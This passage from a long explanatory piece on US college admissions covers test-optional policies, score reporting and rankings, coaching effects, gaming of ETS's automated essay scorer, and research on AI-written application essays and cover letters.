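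So if a college gains from optional testing, one of the proof's assumptions must not hold for it. Having to take the test might deter some applicants. It clearly did when test centres were closed, but Dessein and colleagues doubt that it matters much otherwise, since the SAT takes about three hours and costs $60, with waivers for low-income students. Before the pandemic, 25 states required students to take the SAT or ACT to finish high school. Some students may also refuse on principle to apply to a college that requires a score, or take the requirement as a sign of what the college values.

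According to the College Board (2025), which owns the SAT and so has an interest in the matter, applications to colleges in its research consortium rose by 38% between the classes entering in autumn 2020 and autumn 2024. The extra applications lower colleges' acceptance rates, as do the applications that colleges solicit by mail.

Dessein and colleagues offer another explanation, social pressure. In their model, a college cares about whom it admits but is also worse off whenever "society" disagrees with a decision. Society might be the general public, which in polls favours test scores over legacy status (having a parent who attended), or the college's own students and staff. It judges each decision only on the scores it can see.

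The paper's first example is a college that wants to admit all 100 fencers who apply. Suppose their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the public would accept anyone above 40. If the college requires scores, admitting all the fencers means admitting about 40 people the public objects to. If it makes scores optional and treats fencers who don't submit them as having perfect scores, no fencer has a reason to submit. The public sees 100 fencers without scores, knows that they average 50, and doesn't object to admitting them all.

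The same approach can also let the college reject more applicants. Suppose it wants applicants from New Jersey only if they score above 55, but the public would take any of them above 25. With scores required, the college might compromise on 40. With scores optional, it could treat a missing score as 45 and reject everyone who doesn't submit one. If New Jersey scores also run evenly from 0 to 100, the applicants who withhold their scores, those below 45, average 22.5. The public accepts their rejection because that average is below 25. The college gets closer to the class it wanted, and applicants between 40 and 45 lose their places.

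No one in this model is naive, so the public knows that applicants who withhold scores tend to have lower ones, but it still cannot object to individual cases. Optional testing benefits groups that the college favours more than the public does, hurts other groups, and never benefits the public. The paper doesn't test any of this on admissions records, and "social pressure" is hard to measure, so the idea is more a coherent possibility than a finding. It does help explain why some colleges went back to requiring scores. A college that has promised not to hold a missing score against anyone has less freedom to choose how to interpret one than the college in the examples. In the model, such a college does better by requiring scores if the pressure on it is weak or if it wants much the same students as the public does.

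Competition may matter as well. An applicant who hides a low score and gets into a test-optional college has probably been rejected by rivals that saw the score, so she is more likely to accept the offer. As more of its close rivals require scores, a test-optional college would enroll more of these students. Dessein and colleagues show that this can push colleges towards the same policy, although under other conditions a college does better by differing from its rival.

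Rankings may also influence whom test-optional colleges admit. Michael Conlin, Stacy Dickert-Conlin and Gabrielle Chapman, whose 2013 study Dessein and colleagues cite, found evidence that these colleges considered their published average scores when making admission decisions. They favoured applicants who submitted scores that would raise the average and applicants who withheld scores that would have lowered it. This gaming by colleges makes the published average misleading and changes who gets in.

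### Higher averages from fewer students

Published averages rise under a test-optional policy even if no college is trying to raise them. Suppose the scores of an entering class are spread evenly from 1300 to 1500 every year, and students submit only scores at or above the 25th percentile the college last published. The first published 25th percentile, from when everyone had to submit, is 1350.

| | Share of the class submitting | Published 25th percentile | Published median |
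|---|---|---|---|
| Scores required | 100% | 1350 | 1400 |
| Optional, year 1 | 75% | 1388 | 1425 |
| Optional, year 2 | 56% | 1416 | 1444 |
| Optional, year 3 | 42% | 1437 | 1458 |

By year 3 the median has risen 58 points and the 25th percentile 87, though the students are no different. This is the opposite of unravelling, because each round gives more people a reason to withhold their scores. Real applicants have counsellors and other sources of advice, so this should happen more slowly in practice, but McManus and colleagues also warn that fewer and fewer applicants may submit scores over time.

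The national figures look much like those in the table. College Transitions' *The Test-Optional Paradox* charts federal data on about 113 selective colleges, where the share of students submitting an SAT score fell from 66% in 2015 to 37% in 2024, while the 25th-percentile score rose from 1267 to 1401. Part of that rise may come from a change in the SAT's scale. Education Next's *It’s Still Hard to Earn Admission to America’s Top Colleges* adjusts for this change and finds that the average median score at 78 leading colleges rose from 1378 in 2016 to 1413 in 2023.

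Selective reporting does not explain all of this. Seven of the 78 colleges still required scores in 2023, and the median rose at six of them, though generally by less than elsewhere. Competition for places was also increasing. The table in Petrilli and Kuwayama's *Increase in Median SAT Scores, 1986–2023* shows wide variation among colleges. Between 2016 and 2023, the median rose by 110 points at Johns Hopkins and New York University, and by 10 at MIT, which had restored its requirement by then. It did not change at Yale, which had not restored its requirement, but Yale's median was already 1540 and had little room to rise.

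Under test-optional admissions, a college's published median score may describe only part of its class. At Columbia, the median SAT score submitted by students who entered in autumn 2024 was 1540, according to Higher Ed Dive. But only 44% had submitted an SAT score and 17% an ACT score, so at least 39% had submitted neither. If the students who submitted ACT scores were about as strong as those who submitted SAT scores, and everyone who submitted neither would have scored below 1540, then 1540 was at about the 70th percentile of the class or higher. An applicant with 1500 who compared herself with the published median would have thought she was below average at Columbia, when she might have been well above it.

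U.S. News has changed its treatment of test-optional colleges more than once. It used to deduct 15% from a college's average score if fewer than three-quarters of its entrants had submitted scores. For the 2022 edition, it lowered the threshold to half to allow for the growth of test-optional policies, according to WTOP's *Key changes in how 2022 best colleges rankings were calculated* (2021). A college just under the threshold with an average of 1450 would have counted as having 1232. New America's *COVID or Not, U.S. News Refuses to Budge* criticized the publisher for still giving test-blind colleges arbitrarily low scores.

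A year later U.S. News dropped the deduction. If a college was below the line two years in a row, U.S. News began to shift the weight of its test scores to other measures. At first these were a blend of graduation rates and high-school class standing, according to WTOP's *Key changes in how the 2022-2023 best colleges rankings were calculated* (2022).

This was fairer to colleges that had no scores to report, but it rewards a college for staying just above the threshold. In the example above, a college whose top half submits scores reports an average of 1450 instead of 1400 and gets full credit for it. If slightly fewer students submit, the scores stop counting. A college with strong scores and mediocre graduation rates therefore has a reason to encourage a few more students to submit, while one with weak scores and strong graduation rates has a reason not to.

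### The return of the requirement

MIT restored its testing requirement in 2022–23, arguing that scores helped it find disadvantaged students whose schools offered no advanced courses. Dartmouth followed in early 2024, and Harvard and Caltech announced the same change that April, according to Lorin's *Harvard becomes latest Ivy League school to backtrack on SAT admissions requirement* (2024). Yale had let applicants send Advanced Placement or International Baccalaureate results instead of SAT or ACT scores, but it ended that option in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Columbia Moves to Require Standardized Tests Again* (2026).

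Columbia University was the last Ivy League university to bring back its testing requirement. Its *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026), dated 12 June, requires scores again from August 2027, with waivers for applicants who cannot meet the requirement. A multi-year faculty review had found scores "a useful indicator of potential student success". Notre Dame announced on 9 September that it would also require scores, starting with the same admissions cycle. Its review found a strong correlation between scores and results in class, and concluded that admissions staff were especially likely to overlook first-generation, low-income and rural applicants without scores, much as the Dartmouth researchers had argued. Neither announcement gives figures.

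The reversals have come mostly from the most selective universities. The anti-testing group FairTest counted more than 1,800 colleges that did not require scores for entry in autumn 2023. Dessein and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that most American colleges were still test-optional. Many of those colleges accept most of their applicants, so they lose less by not seeing a score. A requirement might also send some applicants to a rival.

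The University of California went further than most by becoming test-blind, and it is now reconsidering. In 2020, a university task force recommended keeping the tests, warning that first-year grades and retention (the share of students who return for a second year) might otherwise fall. Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that both have since risen, as have graduation rates. Yet roughly 3,000 current and former professors have signed letters asking for the tests back. According to one letter, some instructors have to "reteach middle-school mathematics" alongside university material.

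These facts can all be true. The science professors' main complaint is that the gap in preparation within a class has widened, and an average can rise while the bottom of the class does worse. Professors also set the grades, and may mark or teach differently when their students change. However, the signatories chose to sign and are a small part of a faculty of about 26,000. The pandemic also set back school mathematics regardless of the university's SAT policy.

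The university's Academic Senate will decide by June 2027 whether to recommend the SAT and ACT again. It is also considering Smarter Balanced, a free state test that every 11th grader in California's public high schools already takes, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Academic Senate to consider SBAC as potential SAT, ACT alternative* (2026). Those students couldn't hide a low score by claiming to have none, but applicants from private schools and most other states would need another test.

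The test's present scores are a poor guide to how it would work in admissions, because they matter little to the students taking it. One told the paper that he had "breezed through it as quickly as possible". If a place at Berkeley depended on the result, students would try harder, which might make the scores more informative, as it seems to have done with Brazil's ENEM. Richer families would also start paying for preparation. A university working group rejected the test in 2021, arguing that raising the stakes would reproduce the inequities of the SAT.

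## Does coaching make applicants better or only raise their scores?

The more points coaching adds, the more richer families can improve their children's test results by paying for it. How much this matters depends on what students learn from the coaching.

Coaching is improvement when it teaches the tested skill, such as factoring quadratic equations. A coach can also teach the test's format, such as how long each section lasts and which questions to leave until the end. Or she can teach techniques that the evaluator rewards, such as trying each of the four offered answers in the equation until one works. This is gaming if the college wants to know who can solve equations.

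Learning a test's format doesn't make anyone better at mathematics, but it can make scores more valid. Suppose two students are equally good at mathematics and one loses 20 points because she has never seen the test before. That gap doesn't reflect the ability the college is trying to measure, and an afternoon with a practice test might close it.

A higher score doesn't by itself show whether coaching made a student better at the subject. The best clues come from *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 28 experiments and near-experiments on tests such as the SAT, the ACT and English exams for foreign students. Preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations on average. Courses that taught test-taking skills, such as eliminating wrong answers, raised scores by 0.35, compared with 0.05 for courses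 that didn't. Courses that taught a broad subject without focusing on the test didn't raise scores. In the four studies that also measured performance on a different test or task in the same field, the gain was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

So students seem to have gained mostly from becoming familiar with the test. But courses that taught the tested subject without drilling test questions did as well as courses that drilled, and practice tests made no clear difference, which is odd if familiarity explains most of the gains. *Learning Mathematics Problem Solving through Test Practice* reports a much larger experiment, in which 15-year-olds in 32 countries who had worked through more mathematics problems in one test did slightly better on a second mathematics test, but no better in general reasoning.

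### How many points does coaching add?

In 1998 Kaplan and the Princeton Review, two large coaching companies, both said that their students gained more than 100 points on average on the SAT's 1600-point scale. Their courses cost about $800. *Effects of Coaching on SAT I* (Powers and Rock, 1998) analysed a national sample of more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of whom had taken a course outside school. Education Week (1998) reported that 12% of the coached students raised their verbal score by at least 100 points, compared with 8% of the uncoached. The verbal scores of 36% of the coached students stayed the same or fell. Powers and Rock estimated that coaching raised mathematics scores by 13 to 18 points, according to Derek Briggs's *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* (2001). They worked for ETS, the company that ran the SAT, so they also had an interest in the result.

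A before-and-after gain overstates the effect of a course because most students improve on a second attempt anyway, as they know the test better and have had more schooling. Students who pay for a course also tend to be richer and more motivated. Some sign up because they had a bad day on the PSAT, the practice version of the SAT, and would have recovered without help. Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, found evidence of this rebound in a national survey. Whether or not they were coached, students whose PSAT result fell far below what earlier tests predicted later scored about 25 points higher on the same section of the SAT than comparable students.

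Their main analysis covered 1,552 students who had taken both tests, 357 of them after a commercial course. They adjusted for PSAT scores, grades, family background, homework and signs of motivation. They also matched coached students with uncoached students who, based on the same factors, had been equally likely to take a course. The two methods gave similar estimates of the gain from coaching, 11 to 15 points in mathematics and 6 to 9 in the verbal section, but only the mathematics gain was clearly different from zero.

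| Preparation | Raw figure | Figure after a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial course, 2003–04 | Coached students scored 54 points higher | 17 points, after adjusting for other differences |
| Free online practice, 6–8 hours, 2017 | 90-point gain since the PSAT | 30 points more than non-users gained |
| Free online practice, 20–22 hours, 2017 | 115-point gain since the PSAT | 55 points more than non-users gained |

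The two lower rows still overstate the benefit of the practice, because they subtract only the growth of students who didn't use it. When the College Board announced the 115-point figure, it said it had not yet explored the role of motivation.

Experiments give somewhat larger estimates than surveys, but most of the experiments are small and old. Hao and colleagues' pooled results show that preparing for admission tests raised scores by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 27 SAT points, with a margin of error that includes zero. They also cite a 2012 review of ten experiments that found gains of about 24 points in the verbal section and 33 in mathematics. ACT (2017), which owns the rival test, reviewed some 30 studies and reported a total gain of 25 to 32 points. Even The Princeton Review (2024), in a study of its own customers, found an advantage over non-users of 0.16 standard deviations,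 or roughly 30 points.

Critics think these averages hide what good coaching can do. FairTest's *Redux* cites an earlier report in which the group concluded that well-crafted courses can add 100 points or more. Some courses may well do so, and companies that believe theirs do could run a proper trial. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) found no rigorous study of the expensive one-to-one packages.

### Free practice, private tutors and consultants

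Since 2015 the College Board and Khan Academy, a non-profit teaching site, have offered free personalised SAT practice online. Weatherholtz, Grimaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Khan Academy Official SAT Practice and SAT Achievement*, followed more than half a million students and adjusted for PSAT scores and background. Students who practised for six hours or more scored 21 points higher than non-users. Those who also followed a recommended practice, such as sitting a full practice test, scored 39 points higher than non-users. Both organisations were evaluating their own programme, and keener students may have practised more. Still, the gains were similar for boys and girls, and across ethnic groups and levels of parental education.

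Few students practise that much. About 80% spent under three hours on the site, and only about 8% combined six hours with a recommended habit. In a randomised trial, ACT gave students free access to its online course, and Brookings reports that their scores were no higher than the control group's. More than half never opened the course, although all had said they were interested, and the rest studied for about two hours on average. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering free preparation, and provides very little evidence about the effect of preparation itself. Even among students who bought the course for $39.95, about half never used it.

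Test preparation varies with family background. In a national survey that Brookings analysed, 69% of 11th-graders in the top fifth by social and economic status had prepared for an admission test or taken one by spring 2012, compared with under half in each of the bottom three fifths. Private tutoring costs far more than a course, and the Princeton Review charges $175 to $364 an hour for it. The number of tutoring centres more than tripled between 1997 and 2022, and they are concentrated in rich and well-educated areas. Weatherholtz and colleagues cite a study in which each extra hour of tutoring was associated with 2.34 more SAT points. If the tutoring caused that gain, and the Princeton Review's tutoring had the same effect, each point would cost between $75 and $155.

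Private admissions consultants advise on the rest of the application, including which colleges to try, which activities to take up and what to write about. There is less evidence on whether they help. A pilot experiment published by the economist Christopher Avery in 2010 offered 52 of 107 high-achieving students from poorer families ten hours with a counsellor. The advice hardly changed the quality of their applications. Students who received the offer were about 8 percentage points more likely to enrol at one of the most competitive colleges, but the sample was so small that this could be luck. More than a third of those who accepted the offer didn't follow all the advice. Consultants hired for two or three years may achieve more, or most of their clients may be students who would have got in anyway.

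Parents' willingness to pay is easier to document. Rick Singer, a California consultant, took about $25 million from families and used some of it to bribe college sports coaches and fix test answers. A judge sent him to prison for this in 2023.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

Before language models, some students also learned to write for a machine. E-rater, which ETS uses to score essays on the GRE, a graduate admissions test, adds up countable features, weighted to match human marks as closely as possible. It judges vocabulary by how rare and how long the words are, and development partly by the length of paragraphs. Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT, objects that anyone can supply such features without the quality they stand for. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), he compares this to a decorator buying books by the foot for a client who doesn't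 read.

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay, with sentences such as "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." Perelman paid to submit 19 pairs of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 of the 38 scored a 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit.

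Length is a fair clue to ability in a timed test, because fluent writers write more, but only until students learn to pad their essays. The BABEL essays were both long and full of rare words, so we can't tell from them how much each feature contributed to the scores. ETS researchers had separately replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the scores did not change. Perelman thinks 5% was too small a change to be a good test. His gibberish essays would have failed on the real GRE, because a person also marks every essay, and a second person marks it if the first disagrees with e-rater.

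ETS responded by building a detector for nonsense essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 such essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. The 2016 version gave some of them lower scores, but these were still far too high. The new detector made no mistakes in telling nonsense essays from genuine ones in 41,260 test cases. It flagged fewer than a hundred of 434,656 essays from real examinations, and human markers had given almost all of those the lowest marks or none. Flagged essays go to a human reader.

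Perelman answered that the detector addresses a problem that doesn't exist, since no candidate can run BABEL in an examination hall. Candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, which the detector isn't designed to catch. Cahill and colleagues concede that essays containing only some nonsense may be harder to detect. Evidence suggests that coaches had already found this weakness. ETS researchers reported in 2012 that e-rater marked GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than people did. They suggested one possible reason was that students at coaching schools memorise long passages, which a human reader may recognise as slightly off topic.

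### Would coaching be harmless if everyone had it?

As in the earlier example with 300 places, coaching that helped every applicant equally would not change who gets in. Free practice was supposed to make that help more equal, and it has made access nearly equal. Weatherholtz and colleagues found that students who practise the same amount gain nearly the same amount, but students still differ widely in how much they practise.

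Domingue and Briggs estimated that commercial coaching courses added 24 points for students in the top quarter by socioeconomic status and 7 for everyone else. They suspect that richer families buy better courses, though their data didn't include prices.

Retaking the test is another cheap way to gain an advantage, but only half of SAT-takers do it, and low-income students do it less often. *Take Two*, by Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, compares students who just missed a round number with those who just reached it. A student with 1190 is hardly different from one with 1200, but is more likely to retake the test. Retaking raised scores substantially and led more students to enrol at four-year colleges. If low-income students retook the test as often as others, the gap in four-year enrolment between richer and poorer high-school graduates could shrink by up to 10%.

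The harm from coaching itself looks modest. The half-coached example earlier assumed a gain of about 135 SAT points, which led the college to wrongly admit 50 of its 300 students. With a gain of 25 points, it would wrongly admit about 9. Coaching also can't account for much of the difference in scores between rich and poor. Brookings cites a finding that test-takers from the richest fifth of families were eight times as likely to reach 1300 as those from the poorest fifth.

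College results also suggest this. If coaching had greatly inflated rich students' scores, poorer students with the same scores would do better at college. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, found no sign of this at a group of very selective colleges. However, families who paid for a tutor at 17 can also pay for one at 19, which could hide the effect.

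### What evaluators changed, and what it achieved

Test makers have tried to remove the questions that coaches found easiest to teach, such as the SAT's antonyms, which were dropped in 1994. Domingue and Briggs's estimates for students who left school in 2004 were about the same as those Briggs had found for the class of 1992, although they had thought such changes might have made the test less coachable. A redesign in 2016 reduced the emphasis on vocabulary, which probably made vocabulary drill less effective. Brookings describes an older experiment in which six weeks of computerised drill had added about 40 verbal points. Yet estimates from Khan Academy and the Princeton Review since 2016 are still between 20 and 40 points. Coaches seem to have switched to teaching whatever raised scores on the new test.

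ETS's detector stopped one kind of nonsense, as intended. The GRE's human reader protects against much more, including tricks nobody has thought of yet, but is more expensive.

Colleges have instead put less weight on tests. That reduces what a family gains from coaching, though the industry still takes in billions of dollars, and companies now tell students that submitting a score will help them stand out at colleges where it is optional. The College Board made the SAT essay optional in 2016 and dropped it in 2021. That ended paid coaching for it, but colleges also lost a sample of applicants' supervised writing. Without it, and with fewer test scores, they rely more on the essays that applicants write at home. Klasik notes that these essays, like letters of recommendation, vary with family background, although using them doesn't seem to change much who enrols. Consultants had helped applicants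 with these essays for years, and since late 2022 chatbots have offered help for free.

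## What happened to application essays once applicants could write them with AI?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could get a free essay draft in a minute. Like coaching, this help would not change who gets in if it raised everyone's scores equally, but some applicants did not use AI, others used it to different degrees, and some colleges forbade it.

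### How many applicants used it

The most detailed evidence comes from a large American master's programme in public policy. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications submitted to the programme from 2020 to 2025. Applicants wrote about five essays of 250 to 500 words each and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI.

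Isley and colleagues ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses style to classify a text as written by a person, an AI model or a mixture of the two. They counted an essay only if GPTZero classified it, with high confidence, as mostly written by AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, including 69% of international applicants and 39% of Americans. The table shows how much these percentages depend on the detector and its setting.

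| Year of application | GPTZero, strict setting | GPTZero, loosest setting | Pangram (a rival detector), strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.2% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 17.4% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 65.9% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 75.6% | 45.9% |

The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so almost every flag in the first three rows must be a mistake. On the strict setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged under 1% of applicants. Keeping false flags that rare means missing many people who did use AI, so 56% probably understates the share who broke the rule.

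GPTZero flagged only 29% of all essays in 2025, so most of these applicants did not have a chatbot write the whole essay. Flags were about as common among applicants with high GRE verbal scores as among those with low ones.

*Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* (2026) covers 6,000 essays, half of them from before ChatGPT. GPTZero rated 12.3% of personal essays from the 2023–24 season as more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7% two years earlier. AI use looks similar at the policy programme in the one year that both studies cover, with GPTZero's strict setting flagging 9% of its essays from 2023. Both schools had made applicants certify that AI had not written their essays.

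### Better essays, lower chances

To measure quality, Isley and colleagues had a language model mark every essay from 1 to 5 on seven aspects, such as grammar, voice and commitment to public service. An essay with at most one surface error, for example, got a 5 for grammar. They then had five of the programme's admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each, and weighted the seven marks to match the officers' ratings as closely as possible. The combined mark had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average rating.

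Essay quality rose sharply after 2022, most of all among international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity accounted for most of the rise. Marks for substance, such as how well an essay answered the question, rose less, and some had begun to rise before ChatGPT existed. Part of the measured gain could come from using an AI marker, since AI models tend to rate AI-written text more highly.

Getting a chatbot's help with an essay is gaming if the programme wants to know how well people write unaided. If the programme wants to know whether an applicant has a sensible plan for a career in public service, a chatbot that corrects her English may make the essay a more valid measure, much as an afternoon with a practice test can make a test score more valid. The essay becomes less valid if the chatbot also supplies the plan.

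The better essays did not improve applicants' chances of admission. In 2023 and 2024, each flagged essay was associated with a chance of admission 7.7 percentage points lower. But applicants who used AI differed from the others in many ways, so Isley and colleagues used about 400 facts about each applicant, including grades, work experience and the strength of the references, to predict how many flagged essays she would submit and how likely the programme was to admit her. They then checked whether applicants with more flagged essays than predicted got in less often than predicted.

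After this adjustment, the gap shrank to 1.5 points per flagged essay. Adjusting for essay quality as well widened it to 2.6 points, because AI had improved the essays, and good essays help applicants. Applicants with any flagged essays had 2.3 on average, so their chance was about 3.5 points lower by the first estimate and 6 points lower by the second.

Comparing similar applicants removed four-fifths of the original gap, so an unrecorded difference between applicants could account for some of the rest. For instance, applicants who were less keen on the programme may have been more willing to use a chatbot. The second estimate may also be biased, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge, because it adjusts for essay quality, which is partly a result of using AI. Their results did hold up with Pangram in place of GPTZero, and with looser definitions of an AI-written essay.

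At the medical school, GPTZero's estimates did not predict who got an interview or a place. That study included only 93 accepted applicants from 2023–24, too few to rule out a penalty of a few points.

### Could the admissions officers tell?

The policy programme did not screen essays with a detector, so any penalty for AI must have come from readers who suspected its use. Isley and colleagues tested whether readers could recognise AI-written essays. The five officers who rated the essays for quality also rated how likely each was to be AI-written, on a six-point scale. GPTZero had classed 50 of the 100 essays as AI-written and 50 as human, and the two sets came from similar applicants.

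The officers' suspicion ratings had an AUC of 0.70. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-written essay was rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen human-written one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5, and always ranking the AI essay higher would score 1. One of the five officers gave nearly every essay the same low rating.

Of the essays that officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about 68% as AI-written, and of those they thought were human, it classified 70% as human. These shares imply that officers suspected roughly 71% of the AI essays and 33% of the human ones. Half the essays in the experiment were AI-written, but GPTZero flagged only 22% of those the programme received in 2024. If officers suspected essays in that pool at the same rates as in the experiment, about six in ten of the essays they suspected would have been ones GPTZero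 had not flagged.

The more strongly officers suspected that an essay was written with AI, the lower they tended to rate its quality. Each step up the suspicion scale went with a rating about 0.11 points lower on a six-point scale, or about half a point from one end of the suspicion scale to the other. This held after adjustment for the language model's marks and facts about the applicant. Once suspicion was taken into account, whether GPTZero had classed the essay as AI-written made no clear difference to the rating. A person who naturally writes like a chatbot would therefore probably be marked down too.

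The officers gave both ratings for the same essay, though, so part of the effect may come from officers deciding that a machine wrote the essays they found dull. The essays date from 2023 and 2024, and officers may find the output of newer models harder to spot.

The programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the early results, so Isley and colleagues left out the decisions on 2025 applicants, which their findings might have influenced. Their evidence on admissions comes from two years at one programme that banned AI, and they expect that a college without a ban might see more AI use and a smaller penalty.

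### More varied words, more similar ideas

Readers who mark down AI essays may be reacting to their sameness. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, compared personal statements from 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The applicants applied to four American universities, according to an earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*. After the release, the vocabulary grew more varied, but the ideas grew more alike, both within each essay and across essays. People and AI models still rated the later essays as more creative, apparently because of the varied wording.

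A before-and-after comparison cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes after 2022, so Moon and colleagues also ran experiments. In some of them, according to To Vima, people uploaded essays from before 2022 and had AI revise them or write new ones. Both methods produced the same pattern, but the revised essays kept more of their distinctness than the new ones did.

Greater similarity among essays matters to a college only if the lost differences helped it judge applicants. In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how far each human-written essay strayed from the ideas an AI model typically offered for the same prompt. An essay one standard deviation further from those ideas came from an applicant whose SAT score was, on average, 0.10 standard deviations higher and whose later college grades were 0.05 higher.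 Unusual ideas were therefore a very weak sign of academic strength. A college that lost this information would predict grades almost as well, though it might miss the information more when looking for originality.

### Whose style, and whose penalty?

Chatbots' essays also resemble those of some social groups more than others. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared over 150,000 essays by applicants to the University of California and to a private university's engineering programme with more than 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, wrote for the same prompts. The AI essays varied less in style and were closest to essays by applicants with educated parents and from better-off neighbourhoods. They were also closer to men's essays than women's on the features where men's and women's essays differed most, but this result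 reversed in some of the other comparisons.

An applicant from a poor family who uses a chatbot might therefore sound more like a rich applicant. This might help her if readers reward the style, or hurt her if they notice that it doesn't match the rest of her file. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to a selective university from 2020 to 2024. They treated applicants who received need-based fee waivers as the poorer group, and used word patterns to estimate how much of each essay resembled AI output.

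| | Fee waived | Fee not waived |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of an essay resembling AI text, 2024 | 10% | 8% |
| Applicants in the heaviest-use group, 2024 | 22.7% | 18.7% |
| Fall in the odds of admission when the share is 13% | 22% | 11% |
| Admission rate before ChatGPT | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Admission rate in 2024 | 12.3% | 26.3% |

The odds in the third row compare applicants with the same grades, test scores and other recorded qualities. The admission rates count people on the waiting list as admitted.

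Lee and colleagues suggest that poorer applicants use chatbots in place of tutors and consultants they can't afford. They also cite interviews and observation showing that admissions readers distrust a very polished essay when the rest of the application doesn't match it. This distrust would explain the larger penalty for poorer applicants, but so would a difference in how the two groups use AI. Among applicants whose AI use was detectable, the poorer group's essays were shorter and repeated more words.

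The widening gap in admission rates is weaker evidence. The two groups had already begun to diverge in 2022, perhaps because of test-optional admissions. The Supreme Court then ended race-conscious admissions in 2023. Lee and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the widening.

### What happened to cover letters

Colleges don't put a price on the quality of an admissions essay, so it is hard to say how much information essays have lost. Online hiring gives a clearer measure because employers choose among written proposals with prices attached. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a bid, usually between $30 and $250. They had a language model score how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement, on a scale from 0 to 18.

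Before chatbots, a well-fitted proposal showed that the worker had read the advertisement carefully, and workers who put in this effort were more likely to finish the job. Economists call this a costly signal, which is informative because good workers find it easier or more worthwhile to send. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of getting the job by as much as cutting the bid by $26. By 2024 the figure had fallen to about $15, even though a standard deviation now covered more points on the scale. The value of one extra point fell from about $9 to about $3. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-fitted ones had taken less effort, and a good proposal no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job.

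Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers could compare only price and track record. The simulation is an extreme case, since real employers still gave proposals some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the platform's AI tool, which became available in April 2023 to workers on certain paid plans. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained most from it, which narrowed the differences between workers. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them from letters written with it.

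Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the site. The correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%, which favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or what they paid, at least in the first five months.

College applicants don't have a reputation score, but a college that trusts essays less will have to rely more on grades, test results and what it knows about the applicant's school. That would favour applicants from schools it already knows. The comparison with Freelancer.com has limits, since an employer soon finds out whether a worker can do the job, while a college may wait four years to learn whether a student graduates. Proposals on Freelancer.com also take only a couple of minutes to write, while an applicant may work on an essay for months.

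### Bans, signatures, detectors and interviews

Most colleges have not told applicants whether they may write essays with AI. In a survey of more than 200 admissions officers by the coaching company Kaplan (2025), 68% said their college had no policy. Another 30% said their college banned the practice, up from 25% a year earlier, and only 2% said their college expressly allowed it. In an earlier Kaplan survey reported by Bloomberg Tax, 54% of law schools had no policy either.

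Applicants can also face several AI rules at once. The Common Application treats AI-generated content as fraud (Anderson, *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, 2026), while Boston University lets applicants use AI to support their own ideas. Some colleges, such as Villanova, now set essay questions about AI. Caltech will withdraw an offer from anyone who broke its AI policy, and the University of California warns that it may disqualify applicants over AI-generated answers, according to *Colleges Are Changing How They Read Essays Because of AI*, an article by Top Tier Admissions, which sells admissions advice.

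A signed promise is the simplest way to enforce a ban, but the policy programme's applicants signed one and most of them still submitted a flagged essay. A college could instead permit AI and ask applicants to disclose how they used it. But honest disclosure would be risky if readers keep marking down essays they believe are AI-written.

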